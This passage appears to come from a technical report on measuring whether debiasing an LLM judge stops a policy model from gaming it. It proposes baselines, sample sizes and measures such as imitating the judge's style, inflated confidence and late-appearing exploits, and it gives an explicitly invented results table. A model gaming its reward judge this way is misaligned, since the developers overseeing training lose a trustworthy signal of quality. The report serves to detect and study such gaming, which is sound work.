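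Training runs that use the answer key for the reward show whether the policy can improve at all. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 150 steps of this training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. A smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from zero, so its flat accuracy under an LLM judge would not have been evidence against the judge.

The same experiments show why the test should score each policy's most likely answer rather than a randomly sampled one. In one case, accuracy on sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 training steps, while accuracy on the most likely answers rose by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy give its usual answer more consistently.

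The test also needs many questions. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 questions, which is as large as many of the effects in this field, and about 1.1 points with 2,000.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| True quality | Share of final answers that match the key |
| Family style | Share of outputs that a source classifier assigns to the judge's family |
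| Self-recognition | Share of outputs that the judge, when asked, says it wrote |
| Length | Average number of tokens |
| Confidence | Average stated confidence, compared with accuracy |
| Shared opinions | Share of the policy's answers to opinion questions that match the judge's own, recorded before training |

The classifier's accuracy could mislead, because if both policies moved towards the judge's style, accuracy would rise for the related policy and fall for the unrelated one. The share of outputs that the classifier assigns to the judge's family would rise for both. A second classifier could learn to distinguish the outputs of policies trained against the original judge from those of policies trained against the debiased one, which might reveal changes that nobody thought to list. If the debiasing method is a paraphraser, all these measurements should use the policy's original text.

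The correction is meant to reduce family style and self-recognition. To classify the outcome with Lamparth and colleagues' scheme, the developer would compare the policy trained against the debiased judge with the one trained against the original judge. The outcome would be success if the first policy gave more correct answers while length, confidence and shared opinions stayed the same. It would be substitution if any of those three features changed without a gain in correct answers, and overcorrection if correct answers fell while all three stayed the same.

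Before training, the developer should use the variation between seeds to decide how large a difference counts as a change. If family style falls and nothing else changes, the scheme classifies the result as no effect because quality did not improve. A developer who only wanted to stop the policy from imitating the judge's family could reasonably call that a success.

Suppose the policy from the judge's family gave these invented results:

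| Measure | Before training | Original judge | Debiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 62% | 57% |
| Assigned to the judge's family | 70% | 88% | 71% |
| Judge says it wrote the output | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Average length (tokens) | 210 | 215 | 213 |
| Average stated confidence | 75% | 77% | 88% |
| Opinions shared with the judge | 55% | 58% | 58% |

The correction worked as designed, since family style and self-recognition stayed near their starting levels. But the policy became more confident and less accurate, which is harmful substitution. If confidence had stayed at 77%, the same loss of accuracy would suggest overcorrection. Success would require accuracy above 62% with the last three rows unchanged.

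The values before training help interpret a difference. If training against the original judge had raised confidence from 75% to 88%, and training against the debiased judge had left it at 75%, the difference would be welcome.

The unrelated policy shows whether the result depends on model family. If its confidence also rose by 11 points, the correction probably changed how the judge treats confident text in general. A much larger rise in the related policy would suggest that family style and confidence were linked in that policy's outputs.

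A short run can show that a correction fails, but it cannot rule out exploits that appear late in training, as one did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A developer planning a longer run would therefore have to repeat the measurements during it. Estimating each known tell's exposure beforehand could show which ones to watch first. Where an exact answer exists, the developer could also add runs in which the judge commits to its own answer before judging, since this safeguard remained effective in Zhou's training runs.
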